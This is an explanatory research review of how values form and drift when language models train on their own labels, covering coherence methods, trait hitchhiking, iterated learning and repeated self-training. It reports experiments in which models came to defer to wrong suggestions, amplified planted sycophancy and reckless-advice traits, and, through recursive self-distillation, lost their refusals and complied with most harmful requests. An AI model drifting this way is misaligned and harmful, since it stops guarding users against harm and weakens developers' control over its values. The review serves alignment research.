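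The search starts with a few randomly labelled claims, typically eight. It then picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total score rises. To avoid getting stuck at a local optimum, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

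Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the opposite of each. A labelling that favours honesty and correct code contains no contradictions, but neither does one that favours lying and cheating, so logic alone isn't enough to choose between them. The model assigns the honest labelling a higher probability because of how people use the word "harmless" in the text it learned from, so the value comes from that text.

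A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on its own labels for about 2,000 pairs of answers, matched the majority preference of four human raters on 68.0% of test pairs. Fine-tuning on human labels gave 65.5%, and on labels from GPT-4o 65.2%. Each human training label came from one person, while the test used a majority vote. The self-made labels were therefore a better guide to majority opinion than single annotators' judgments, which is less surprising than a model knowing people's values better than people do.

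The researchers then used a variant of the method on 5,000 pairs with a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet, describing the task only as finding the more "helpful, harmless, and honest" output. They trained a reward model on the resulting labels and used it to train an assistant. Anthropic's production reward model rated this assistant about as highly overall as one trained with high-quality human labels. The new assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. A pretrained model and a one-sentence description were enough to produce most of what people usually mean by a well-behaved assistant.

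Wen and colleagues also made sets of labels that were as accurate as the self-made ones but had random errors, and these worked substantially worse. They suspect that self-made labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, even the self-made labels that count as wrong follow a consistent standard, which comes from the model rather than from the people whose judgments define the right answer.

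### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which their method was bound to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and labeled that one as better. They described the task only as choosing the better poem. The method did no better than random guessing, and they concluded that the method can't elicit a concept unless it is "salient" to the pretrained model.

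The 70-billion-parameter model could surely tell whether a poem mentioned the sun, but it had no way of finding out that this person considered such poems better. Its failure shows only that labels chosen to predict one another can't reveal a private taste that nobody has described. This leaves open whether self-made labels can express such a taste once someone describes it. A judge told to "prefer poems about the sun" could presumably do so, though Wen and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

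A more worrying failure occurs when the prompt does state the criterion and the model labels by something else. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods for this failure. One was a method related to internal coherence maximization that needs less compute, in which a model relabels a set of examples several times, each time using its previous labels as a guide. The test set contained political statements labelled for both factual accuracy, as rated by fact-checkers, and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. When the prompt asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for political leaning, every method produced labels that matched the leaning. When it asked for accuracy, nearly all of them still produced labels that matched the leaning more closely than the accuracy.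 On a set of online comments, most methods labelled by toxicity at least as much as by sexual explicitness even when the prompt asked for explicitness, although the relabelling method did not.

These results only partly support the pretraining view. The labels tracked a politically charged distinction that the prompt hadn't specified, and in the methods that used no labels, only the model could have supplied it. But in Young's account the prompt selects the direction the judge uses, and here the labels followed a different criterion from the one in the prompt. The model was small and judged without reasoning first, so a large current judge may well follow the prompt's criterion better.

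Canavan and colleagues also found overconfidence. They mixed solutions to math problems with liberal and conservative claims about what ought to be done. Ideally, a method would give extreme scores to the solutions, which are right or wrong, and middling scores to the political claims. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the two sets of scores were about equally extreme. A loop that keeps only its most confident labels therefore might not screen out contested value judgments.

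### Coherence optimization

Qiu and colleagues offer a general theory of why labels that fit together can be better than labels made one at a time. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2 | answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3 | answers 1 and 2) + …

where the probabilities come from a starting model, which they call the prior. The sum is the log-probability of the whole set. Internal coherence maximization is a close relative that predicts each label from all the others and not only from the earlier ones. To find a coherent set, Qiu and colleagues repeatedly pick one question and have the model answer it again in light of its current answers to the rest.

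The most coherent set of answers can include some that the model wouldn't favour individually. In their example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses for burgers and for fries. It gives mayonnaise on both a probability of 30%. The other 70% is split evenly among four pairs, which combine mustard or something else on burgers with ketchup or something else on fries. For burgers alone, mustard is a better guess than mayonnaise, at 35% against 30%, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair. If the questions were about euthanasia and abortion, optimising for coherence could reverse the model's usual verdict on each.

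They observed something like this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which repeatedly answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time in light of its other answers. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, even though there were three times as many of them. For example, the model came to describe photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They say they picked the set-up in which the effect was clearest, and that two others gave less consistent results. The effect also concerns style more than values. But it shows how a tendency from one kind of question can spread to all the others without anyone adding it.

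On this view, the supervision comes from the prior. Qiu and colleagues prove that, for one family of methods, a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is closest to the process that generated the data. A pretrained model is usually the closest prior available. They acknowledge that the bound covers only the worst case and that they haven't compared their method with rival ones. They also say that coherence optimization amplifies a truthful tendency that pretrained models already have. If true answers fit together less well under the prior than an average set of answers does, the method may settle on a consistent set of falsehoods.

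Their experiments cover mathematics and ratings of chatbots, not preference labels, and the proof assumes that each question has a right answer. For values, they suggest using a model that already has good values as the prior, since deceptive behaviour would be improbable under it. That may work, but someone would first have to give the model those values.

Qiu and colleagues hope that coherence can also correct moral errors. They say that people abandoned the defence of slavery, for example, because it clashed with the idea of universal human rights. But by their account, that idea was new, and the old outlook had to accommodate it. A model can use such an idea against a prejudice if both are in its pretraining text. If a model in a closed loop had learned only the prejudice and its justifications, its views might be perfectly coherent.

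### What a constitution contributes

The more each principle in a human-written constitution spells out, the more the values in labels made under it can be attributed to the constitution.

The principle "Choose the less harmful response" names a value but doesn't specify whether mocking a politician is worse than mocking a neighbour, or whether a small risk of injury outweighs guaranteed embarrassment. The judge has to fill in these details from what it absorbed in pretraining, and judges built on Llama and on Gemma might fill them in differently. On this view, most of the value content in the labels comes from the judge's weights, and the principle mainly selects which parts of it to apply.

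To follow the principle "Prefer poems about the sun", a model must have learned in pretraining to recognise the sun in a poem. It needn't ever have encountered anyone who judged poems this way, because the prompt supplies the whole preference. Young describes both kinds of principle as activating a direction that the model already has, but for the sun principle that is true only of the concept. A constitution can combine familiar concepts into preferences that no pretraining text expresses.

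Young predicts that training on AI feedback will fail for norms that pretraining doesn't represent well, such as those of particular cultures or those that emerge after the model's training. A constitution could supply such a norm if people can put it into words the model understands. But Young is probably right that human labels remain necessary for norms that people apply by intuition and can't easily describe. Wen and colleagues likewise expect people to keep writing the constitutions and to check whether models interpret them as intended.

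### What the view concedes and denies

People who hold the pretraining view agree that self-made labels can encode values the seed data never contained. But they think those values must already be present somewhere in the starting state, which includes the base model and the judge's prompt.

In Young's equations, the denial means that training moves the writing direction from w to w + v_c/β, a combination of two directions that already existed. If the representations contain no direction for animal welfare, for example, no number of rounds will produce one. The denial is still compatible with large changes in what the model prefers, because combining old directions can produce a model quite unlike the original, as when the harmful constitution turned a slight preference for safety into a clear preference for danger.

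It also depends on the representations staying fixed. Young points out that training may change them, so that the same constitution activates a different direction in the next round, and leaves the consequences to future work. If the representations do change, knowing the original directions wouldn't be enough to predict where the loop ends up.

The view can be tested. If it is right, loops that share seed data and a constitution but start from different base models should end up with different values, and the differences should follow the base models' initial leanings. Loops that also share a base model should end up with much the same values, whatever random numbers they use.

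## The view that selection and chance inside the loop produce new values

The third view is that the loop itself can produce values, so two loops with the same starting state may end up with different ones. On this view, the loop is like animal breeding, which can turn ordinary animals into a breed nobody had seen before. The starting state supplies the raw material, but repeated selection and luck determine which values result.

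### A round as selection

In each round the policy's answers vary, the judge keeps some of them, and training makes the next policy write more answers like those. Biologists describe the effect of such a process on a trait with an equation that George Price published in 1970. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for language models. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as caution, and let w be the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. Then:

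change in the average of s = Cov(w, s) + average of (w × change in s)

The second term matters only if the same answer can score differently on a trait after training, as it might when researchers measure the trait inside the network. For traits visible in the text, this term is zero, because a cautious answer is just as cautious whichever version of the model writes it. Only the covariance remains, and it is positive when training favours answers that have more of the trait.

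Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a medical question, with caution scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Training halves the probability of the first two, leaves the third alone and doubles the fourth. Average caution rises from 0.5 to 0.625. This increase of 0.125 equals the covariance between the answers' caution scores and the factors by which training multiplied their probabilities.

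This can happen even if the judge gives no weight to caution. The most cautious answer may have won because it was the best organised. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that rises or falls in this way a hitchhiker, and compare it to the results of a Soviet breeding experiment that began in 1959. Dmitry Belyaev selected silver foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

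To test the equation, the researchers trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included someone else's suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion on the test questions. When the suggestions were right a quarter of the time or less, no better than guessing among four options, it ignored them. The covariances, added up over training, predicted the final change to within 0.033.

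Training produced deference even though deference was not part of the reward criteria. This wasn't a self-labelling loop, however, because the reward came from an answer key. Whether deference earned reward depended on the accuracy of the suggestions, which came with the questions. Someone who holds the closed-loop view can therefore trace the deference back to the starting state.

### Forecasting the next round

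The Price equation accounts for a change once the new probabilities are known. Breeders want a forecast, and for this they use the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

If a flock averages 4 kg of wool per sheep and the farmer breeds only from sheep that average 5 kg, the selection differential is 1 kg. With a heritability of 0.4, the lambs will grow up to average 4.4 kg.

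In a self-labelling loop, the selection differential is the average value score of the answers the judge kept, minus the average for all the candidates. It depends on two quantities. Spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' value scores, and agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. Approximately:

average of the kept answers = average of all candidates + spread × agreement

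With an average of 0.5, a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.6, the kept answers average 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68. If training moves the policy all the way to what the judge kept (a heritability of one), the next round starts at 0.68. The formula leaves out a multiplier for how selective the judge is. That multiplier is close to one when the judge keeps two answers out of six, because the top two of six draws from a bell curve average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge kept one answer in a hundred, the multiplier would be about 2.5.

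A five-week project in 2026 on value dynamics, the study of how values change in loops like these, tested this forecast. The researcher fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to be either risk-seeking or prone to writing insecure code. Risk-seeking was scored as the share of answers that chose a risky gamble. To score insecure coding, the untrained model rated how insecure the trained model's descriptions of its own coding habits were. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers per prompt, a judge compared each with an alternative answer, and the researcher fine-tuned the model on the two the judge preferred. The judge and the source of the candidates varied between runs.

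| Forecast | Average error on a scale from 0 to 1 | Error when assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Next round, from the answers the judge kept | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| End of the run, from measurements in the first round | 0.118 | 0.431 |

The one-round rule is only a modest improvement on assuming that nothing changes. The forecast for the whole run is more impressive because it never updates the spread and agreement measured in the first round. The values moved mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off, as one would expect, because selection reduces the variation it depends on. Once the gamble makes up 95% of answers, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.22.

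Two further trials, each a single experiment, suggest that spread and agreement drive the change. In one, the candidates had become so alike that the value stopped changing, and it began to change again after the researcher added answers from the base model. In the other, the value had climbed almost to the top of the scale, and it fell after the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer.

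The most important result for the third view is that the value rose in some runs and fell in others, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. The judge's agreement with a value depends on which candidates it is given, and training keeps changing those candidates, so chance differences between runs can change what the judge later favours. A forecast that fixes agreement at its first-round level can't account for this.

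These were short runs with small models and only two values, and they used ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers instead of DPO. The researcher had installed both values before the loop began. The project therefore shows that a loop can strengthen or weaken a value, and that chance can determine which happens, but not that a loop can create a value the model didn't already have.

### When the judge's taste changes too

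In a self-rewarding loop, the judge and the policy are the same model, so training that changes the answers can also change the preferences that select them. A well-known parallel in evolutionary biology is the male long-tailed widowbird, whose tail feathers are about half a metre long. Soubki and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which Malte Andersson glued extra length onto some males' tails. Those males mated more successfully, though he found no sign that tail length affected how well they held their territories. Decades earlier, Ronald Fisher had proposed that such ornaments can become exaggerated through a runaway process. Females who prefer long tails tend to have sons with long tails and daughters who share the preference, so the tail and the preference for it grow together.

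A small chance difference could grow in a loop if the judge comes to prefer the kind of answer the model already writes most, whether risky or safe. In a simple example, the average value score starts near 0.5, the spread stays at 0.3, and the judge's agreement is always twice the distance of the average from 0.5. Each round then multiplies that distance by 1.6. A run that starts at 0.52 reaches 0.84 after six rounds, while one that starts at 0.48 falls to 0.16. Sampling a limited number of answers could easily produce the initial difference of 0.04.

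The calculation uses an arbitrary factor of two and assumes that learning to write a certain kind of answer makes a model rate that kind more highly. Zhu and colleagues' experiment on corrupted labels is consistent with this assumption, since errors grew much faster when the judge changed along with the policy than when it kept its original weights.

### Why some traits spread further than others

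Not every trait that appears in winning answers becomes a general tendency. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses the training pressures behind these changes as measurable quantities, so researchers can test explanations that have mostly been qualitative.

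One such pressure may be varied training. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training makes a model likelier to reason about how to earn reward, instead of behaving in ways that merely happen to earn it. Enough variety could make this reward-seeking win even if it was rare at the start, though the rarer it was, the more variety this took. Simple counting makes the result plausible. If 1,000 training updates cover ten kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one kind can benefit from 100 of them, while a strategy that works on all ten can benefit from all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick can benefit from only ten updates, while a strategy that works on every kind can still benefit from all 1,000.

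If preference labels work the same way, a self-labelling loop favours traits that the judge rewards on every subject. Knowing tax law helps an answer win comparisons about tax, while sounding certain, if the judge rewards it, can help on many other subjects too. Selection would then favour stable tendencies that show across many prompts, which fits the earlier definition of value content. Because the loop covers so many subjects, a habit that was rare in the base model and absent from the seed data could become one of the trained model's main characteristics.

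A behaviour's initial frequency still matters a great deal. In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, a behaviour is reinforced in proportion to how often the model already produces it. If two behaviours earn the same advantage in reward, one that appears in 10% of answers is reinforced ten times as strongly as one that appears in 1%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates such rich-get-richer effects.

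The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) bases its forecasts on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and on its selective advantage, meaning how strongly the reward favours it. After fitting one constant to a single run, the developers compared the predicted and actual gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs and found a correlation of 0.79. They also found that reinforcement learning could dramatically change how common behaviours were. Behaviours that the reward targets are therefore fairly predictable from the starting model and the reward together. Hitchhiking traits may be less predictable, since nobody designs the reward with them in mind.

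### Learners who teach one another

Selection isn't the only way a loop can lose touch with its seed data. Cognitive scientists study a process called iterated learning, in which each learner is taught by the previous one, as children learn a language from adults who once learned it themselves. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of learners who follow the rules of probability. Each learner starts with the same prior, which gives the probability of every hypothesis before seeing any data. After seeing some data from the previous learner, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior:

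P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The learner then draws a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, over successive learners, the probability of choosing each hypothesis converges to its prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

For example, suppose there are two norms for delivering bad news, gentle and blunt, and the gentle norm has a prior probability of 70%. Learners with the gentle norm write gentle answers 80% of the time, and learners with the blunt norm write them 20% of the time. Each learner sees one answer, then adopts the gentle norm with a probability of 90% if the answer was gentle and 37% if it was blunt.

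| Learners after the first | Chance of the gentle norm if the first learner was blunt | Chance if the first learner was gentle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 80% |
| 2 | 63% | 73% |
| 3 | 68% | 71% |
| Many | 70% | 70% |

The distribution of norms across chains stops changing once it matches the prior. If 70% of chains already have the gentle norm, matching the prior, their data are distributed as the prior predicts, and sampling from the posterior gives 70% again. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* calls this the stationary distribution, reached once the first learner's hypothesis no longer has any influence. Showing each learner more data slows convergence but doesn't change the final distribution.

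In a self-labelling loop, the seed data correspond to what the first learner believed, and the prior corresponds to the base model and its prompt. On this analogy, the influence of the human seed disappears and the values of pretraining remain, which supports the pretraining view. But the 70% figure describes a large number of chains. Any single chain keeps switching between the norms, so chance determines whether its hundredth learner is gentle or blunt. The same would be true of the single model a developer releases.

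The analogy is also imperfect because each learner in the theorem starts from the same prior. Yuan and colleagues continued training the same model from round to round, so its earlier labels shaped the model that started the next round. A developer can also keep mixing the seed data into later rounds, which keeps its influence from disappearing.

### Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis

The outcome changes if learners adopt the most probable hypothesis instead of drawing one at random. In the example, a learner who sees a blunt answer now always adopts the blunt norm, because the gentle norm has only a 37% chance of being right. The prior no longer makes any difference, and in the long run the two norms are equally common. But if the norms are harder to tell apart, with each showing in only 60% of answers, the gentle norm is still more likely after a blunt answer, at 61%. Every learner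 then adopts the gentle norm, although the prior gave it only a 70% chance.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply this version to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that the chain eventually settles on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior, though not necessarily the highest peak. The result doesn't hold for every small sample, since the first case above never settles. If a filter, such as a judge, removes some hypotheses in each round, the chain settles on a peak among those that remain.

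They first tested the theory without changing any weights. They gave models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, examples of which objects turned on a light. Each model guessed the rule and wrote new examples for the next copy of itself. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an unrelated instruction to the prompt to turn off the screen after the experiment. The original examples didn't establish the screen's role. Over the generations, the models became almost certain of one rule, often one in which the screen was off, especially when the examples provided little evidence against it.

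The models' rules also stopped fitting some of the original examples. With one version of GPT-3.5, the final rule correctly predicted an average of only 4.8 of the eight examples the chain had started from. The figure rose to 7.0 when the model checked each proposed rule against those examples, and to 7.7 when an outside program did the checking. A model that repeatedly learns from its own output can therefore lose even what the seed data does determine, unless that output keeps being checked against the seed data.

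In a second experiment, a model invented 20 acronyms per generation after seeing the previous 20. The researchers expected it to favour acronyms that are common words, which are generally easier for language models to produce. When common words made up 20% to 50% of the starting acronyms, they made up more than 92% of the final ones, and when they started at 10%, they reached 44%. Passing on only acronyms that weren't common words kept the final share of common words at or below 50%.

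The third experiment did change the weights. Ren and colleagues used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on its own answers, which another model had ranked for helpfulness. The trained model's answers grew much longer than those from ordinary training on human feedback. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth and kept the answers helpful, but demanding very short answers made them much less helpful.

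In all three experiments, the loop strengthened a tendency that its seed data didn't contain. But each tendency had a source in the starting state, either the stray sentence in the prompt or a preference the model already had. The experiments are therefore better evidence that loops amplify tendencies than that they invent them. The screen example shows that the source can be trivial, since a sentence irrelevant to the task determined which rule won.

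### Values fixed by chance

The clearest case for the loop itself producing a value is one where the model starts with no leaning. In the earlier example of accuracy and deference, the seed leaves deference open. If the model's weight on deference is exactly zero and it labels 100 pairs whose answers are equally accurate but differ by one unit in deference, each label is in effect a coin flip.

If the more deferential answer wins k of the 100 pairs, the best-fitting weight is log(k / (100 − k)). Its standard error is

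1 / √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2

A typical run therefore gives the model a weight of about 0.2 in either direction, which matches a 55 to 45 split. An exact tie, which would leave the weight at zero, happens only 8% of the time.

Suppose the loop then uses hard labels, which always mark the likelier answer as the winner. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.2 grew under such labels until the model preferred the deferential answer 95% of the time after three rounds, and by the same process a weight of −0.2 leads to a model that prefers it only 5% of the time. Two runs from the same starting state can therefore end with firm and opposite values, and nothing in that state explains the difference.

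Collecting more labels doesn't necessarily help. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error shrinks to 0.02. But hard labels depend on the direction of a leaning and hardly at all on its size, so under the same penalty on large changes as before, a weight of 0.02 still jumps to about 1.6 in the first round, compared with 1.7 for a starting weight of 0.2.

If the model instead draws every verdict at random according to its current preference, nothing pushes the weight consistently one way, but each round adds a new error. After 25 rounds of 100 labels, these errors typically add up to a weight of about 1 in either direction, or a 73% preference. Biologists call the equivalent process in small populations genetic drift, and *Structural Drift* suggests modelling chains of learners the same way, with features of a language in place of gene variants. Only labels that record the model's exact probabilities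 would keep the weight at zero.

Real models rarely have a leaning of exactly zero, so how often chance matters depends on the size of the leaning and the number of relevant labels. If the starting weight is 0.05, which is a preference of about 51%, most labels in a sample of 100 will go against the leaning about 40% of the time. In a sample of 10,000, this happens less than 1% of the time. The first self-labelled set of Yuan and colleagues contained 3,964 pairs, but if deference was the main difference in only one pair in 40, about 100 labels would have determined whether the set favoured deference. Chance should therefore have most influence on values that the base model barely leans towards and the questions rarely raise. It should have very little influence on strong leanings, such as those that Christian and colleagues found in Llama and Gemma.

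### Does selection only choose among what is already there?

One objection to this view is that selection needs existing variation. Soubki and colleagues point out that when training is described with the Price equation, it multiplies the probabilities of existing answers, so a trait that no answer shows can't become more common. The base model supplies the answers, so according to this objection, every value the loop could select was there from the beginning.

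Two other works make the objection more precise. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that what a model tries during training determines which motivations the reward evaluates. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied agents in a simple simulated world and found a threshold in how many groups of attempts were likely to include a success with a new action. Below it, training only sharpened what the agent already did, while above it the agent discovered the new action and applied it under other rules as well.

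Taken literally, the objection implies that a language model's starting state contains every value along with its opposite, because the model gives nearly every possible text some probability, however small. That can't explain why a model ends up with one value and not the other. The practical version of the objection, which considers only what the model is likely to produce, is more informative but also less restrictive, because even rare traits can appear in a large sample. If a trait appears in one answer in 1,000, a round with 4,000 questions and four answers to each will include it about 16 times.

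Selection can also combine common parts into a whole that the starting model would practically never produce. Suppose thorough deference to authority consists of ten separate habits, such as citing officials and declining to criticise them, and each appears independently in 10% of answers. All ten appear together in one answer in ten billion, too rarely to turn up among the answers being judged. If the judge slightly favours each habit and the loop raises each to 90%, all ten appear together in 35% of answers. A defender of the closed-loop view would call this the amplification of ten existing habits, which is fair as a description of the separate habits. But the overall outlook was absent from the answers judged in the early rounds, and the judge's prompt need not describe it.

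The best reply to the objection is that the variants were already available, but something else determined which of them won. When people first drove cars, they could use either side of the road, and a country's choice of the left may have depended only on what a few early drivers happened to do. Keeping left still became a real rule once everyone followed it. Similarly, a model with no leaning towards or against deference has both options, and the random numbers contain no values. The loop creates the firm preference by turning a chance imbalance into a rule.

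This reply applies only when repeated runs diverge, and there is still little evidence that they do in actual language models. The most direct example is the set of runs in the value dynamics project that differed only in their random seeds, but those runs began with a value that the researcher had installed. If such divergence turns out to be common, a developer who runs a loop once and gets a deferential model could search the seed data, the judge's prompt and the pretraining text for a cause that isn't in any of them.

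## What experiments show about values over repeated rounds

Several groups have run training loops for many rounds and measured the model along the way. Most planted a value before the first round or supplied the training labels themselves, so their results are better evidence about when an existing value grows or fades than about whether a loop can create one.

### Seven planted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted one of seven traits in a model and then trained each new version on text that the previous version had written. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) The traits were a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, cynicism about human nature, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and "misalignment", which here meant giving reckless financial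 advice. The seed data, written by language models, contained examples of every trait, but some traits were nearly absent from the model beforehand. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model initially scored about 2 out of 100 for hopelessness, though about 23 for sycophancy.

GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores, based on answers to 12 questions per trait. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the score just after seeding.

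In most of the experiments, the model only imitated text, with no judge and no preference labels. Each round normally started from a fresh copy of the initial model, so a trait could pass to the next round only through the text. Traits usually held steady or faded. When the models wrote free-standing documents, traits grew stronger in 12 of 270 runs. When they wrote chat answers, tiny changes in the amount of data could decide the outcome. In one set-up, superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples, but with 26 it had nearly vanished by the sixth round.

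Sampling error may explain much of this, because these runs used only 30 or 40 new answers per round. If a trait appears in half of a model's answers, its share in a sample of 30 is typically off by nine percentage points, compared with less than two in a sample of 1,000. Bliss scores did stay roughly constant when the researchers used 250 or 1,000 answers per round. Where a trait grew, the text often became incoherent. One model reached almost the maximum score for luckiness by writing little except emojis.

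Roe and colleagues then repeated some of the chat set-ups in which a trait had grown, using the same seeded model and new random numbers. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, but the rate varied from 20 of 30 for hopelessness in the standard set-up to none of 20 for superstitious optimism. As in the value dynamics project, runs from the same starting state diverged. But the researchers chose these set-ups because they had already produced growth once, so some of the original cases were probably flukes. The runs also differed only in how strongly they expressed a planted trait.

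When the researchers retrained the seeded model as well, only 1 of 170 runs showed growth, partly because retraining often failed to produce the trait at all. For hopelessness, increasing the number of seed examples from 14 to 16 raised the seeded model's score from about 5 to about 40.

### Restarting and continuing

Amplification was much more reliable with DPO. Roe and colleagues tested four of the traits on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, again planting each one with seed data. In every later pair, the newest model's answer won and the initial model's answer lost, without a judge reading either. The researchers chose this rule to imitate users who consistently prefer a newer model's answers.

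When each round continued from the previous round's model, bliss grew strongly, superstitious optimism grew in most settings, cynicism grew moderately and reckless advice barely changed. The text mostly stayed coherent, although sentences became much shorter in some runs. When each round restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly didn't grow. In the one exception, the score stopped rising after the second round.

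Suppose 10% of the initial model's answers show a trait, and a round of DPO triples the odds of the trait. If every round restarts from the initial model, the odds rise from 1/9 to 3/9, so 25% of answers show the trait after each round. If each round continues from the previous round's model, the odds triple every time, and 96% of answers show the trait after five rounds. In practice the size of the effect varies from round to round, but without restarts the effects accumulate.

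Training the same model across rounds without restarting isn't enough by itself to amplify a trait. Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they trained a single model this way on its own documents. Imitation pulls a model towards the level of the trait already in the text, whereas their DPO labels kept pushing it away from an older model. Restarting doesn't fully prevent amplification either. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a bias grew rapidly in the early rounds of a loop that restarted the policy each time but updated its preference data.

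Yuan and colleagues used an ordinary self-labelling loop. They continued training from the latest model each round, but both answers in each pair came from the same version, so the winner was never from a newer model than the loser. A trait would grow steadily in their loop only if the judge kept favouring answers that showed it, or answers with another feature that tended to accompany it.

The DPO runs also show how a trait from the seed data can be mistaken for a new one. The seed data had planted the trait too weakly for the test to detect, so the scores after seeding were still close to the initial model's. They rose only in later rounds. A researcher who measured the model just before the first self-generated round could have wrongly concluded that the trait was absent and that the loop had created it.

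### Self-distillation and the loss of refusals

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a much larger change, and nobody had planted the behaviour that grew. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and some extra text, called a cue, while the student sees only the question. Training adjusts the student to reduce the gap between their predictions for each next word. In the version with the largest effects, the teacher writes the answer and training minimises

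the sum over words of KL(π(next word | question, cue, answer so far) ‖ π(next word | question, answer so far))

The updated student then becomes the next teacher, forming a loop in which a model supplies its own training signal. This differs from preference labelling because nobody compares two answers.

The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. Adding the cue "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to a prompt did not make the original models more compliant. For comparison, the researchers used the cue "Do not help with my request".

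They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other harmful requests. With "Excellent" as the cue and the teacher writing the answers, compliance rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B. When the student wrote the answers, compliance reached 47% to 57%. The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same. Scores on school mathematics and instruction-following did not fall, so a general capability test would not have detected the change.

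For Qwen3 14B, the 97% figure came after six passes through the 20 requests, or 120 updates. The researchers reported results from the pass with the highest harmfulness on a smaller set of test questions, excluding models whose output had become incoherent. The figures therefore show how far a model can drift while remaining coherent, but not where it would settle.

The effect grew with model size. Across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, compliance fell in the smallest model and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, so the cue gives a stronger training signal. They also replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user instructed to be positive and accept refusals. Compliance in Qwen3 14B still rose to as much as 64%. When the simulated user commented on finished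 answers, they instructed it to praise whatever the model wrote, so it would also have praised harmful answers once they appeared.

Two control experiments show that repetition was essential. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original teacher's 20 safe answers slightly reduced compliance, and keeping the original model as the teacher throughout did not increase it either. Unlike a fixed teacher, a teacher that changes with the student keeps moving the student's target, so small changes can add up, much as they do in continued DPO.

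This explains the size of the change better than its direction. The cue didn't raise compliance at first, so repeating its initial effect should not have raised it either. The researchers found that the trained models differed from the original mainly in the first few words of their answers, where earlier work had found that safety training has most of its effect. They suspect that the cue slightly shifts these words and that repetition amplifies the shift, but they present this only as an initial hypothesis.

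### A new value or a lost one?

Neither the cues nor the safe answers recommended compliance with harmful requests. The model could already comply, because pretraining teaches a model to continue all kinds of text and safety training later teaches it to decline some requests. The simplest interpretation is that the loop gradually removed the refusals and left an earlier tendency to answer whatever the user asks.

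Other work supports this interpretation. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points over 500 steps of self-training, in three model families and under two training methods. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model tested became less safe after training on self-generated data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless instructions from other sources can weaken refusals. If such different kinds of training have the same effect, refusal is probably just fragile.

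A model with a new preference for harm might volunteer dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions or, when acting as judge, prefer the more harmful of two equally complete answers. Tests of compliance with harmful requests can't distinguish such a model from one that has merely stopped refusing. Losing a refusal is still value drift, since the model gives less weight to avoiding harm. This loss also shows that a training loop can remove a value without any text that argues against it.

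### Which stage of training sets expressed values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, with the preference training that usually follows. They saved versions of four Llama and Qwen base models throughout training and measured their stances on 11 topics. Supervised fine-tuning shifted their stances more, and it did so quickly. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration nearly peaked within the first 9% of training.

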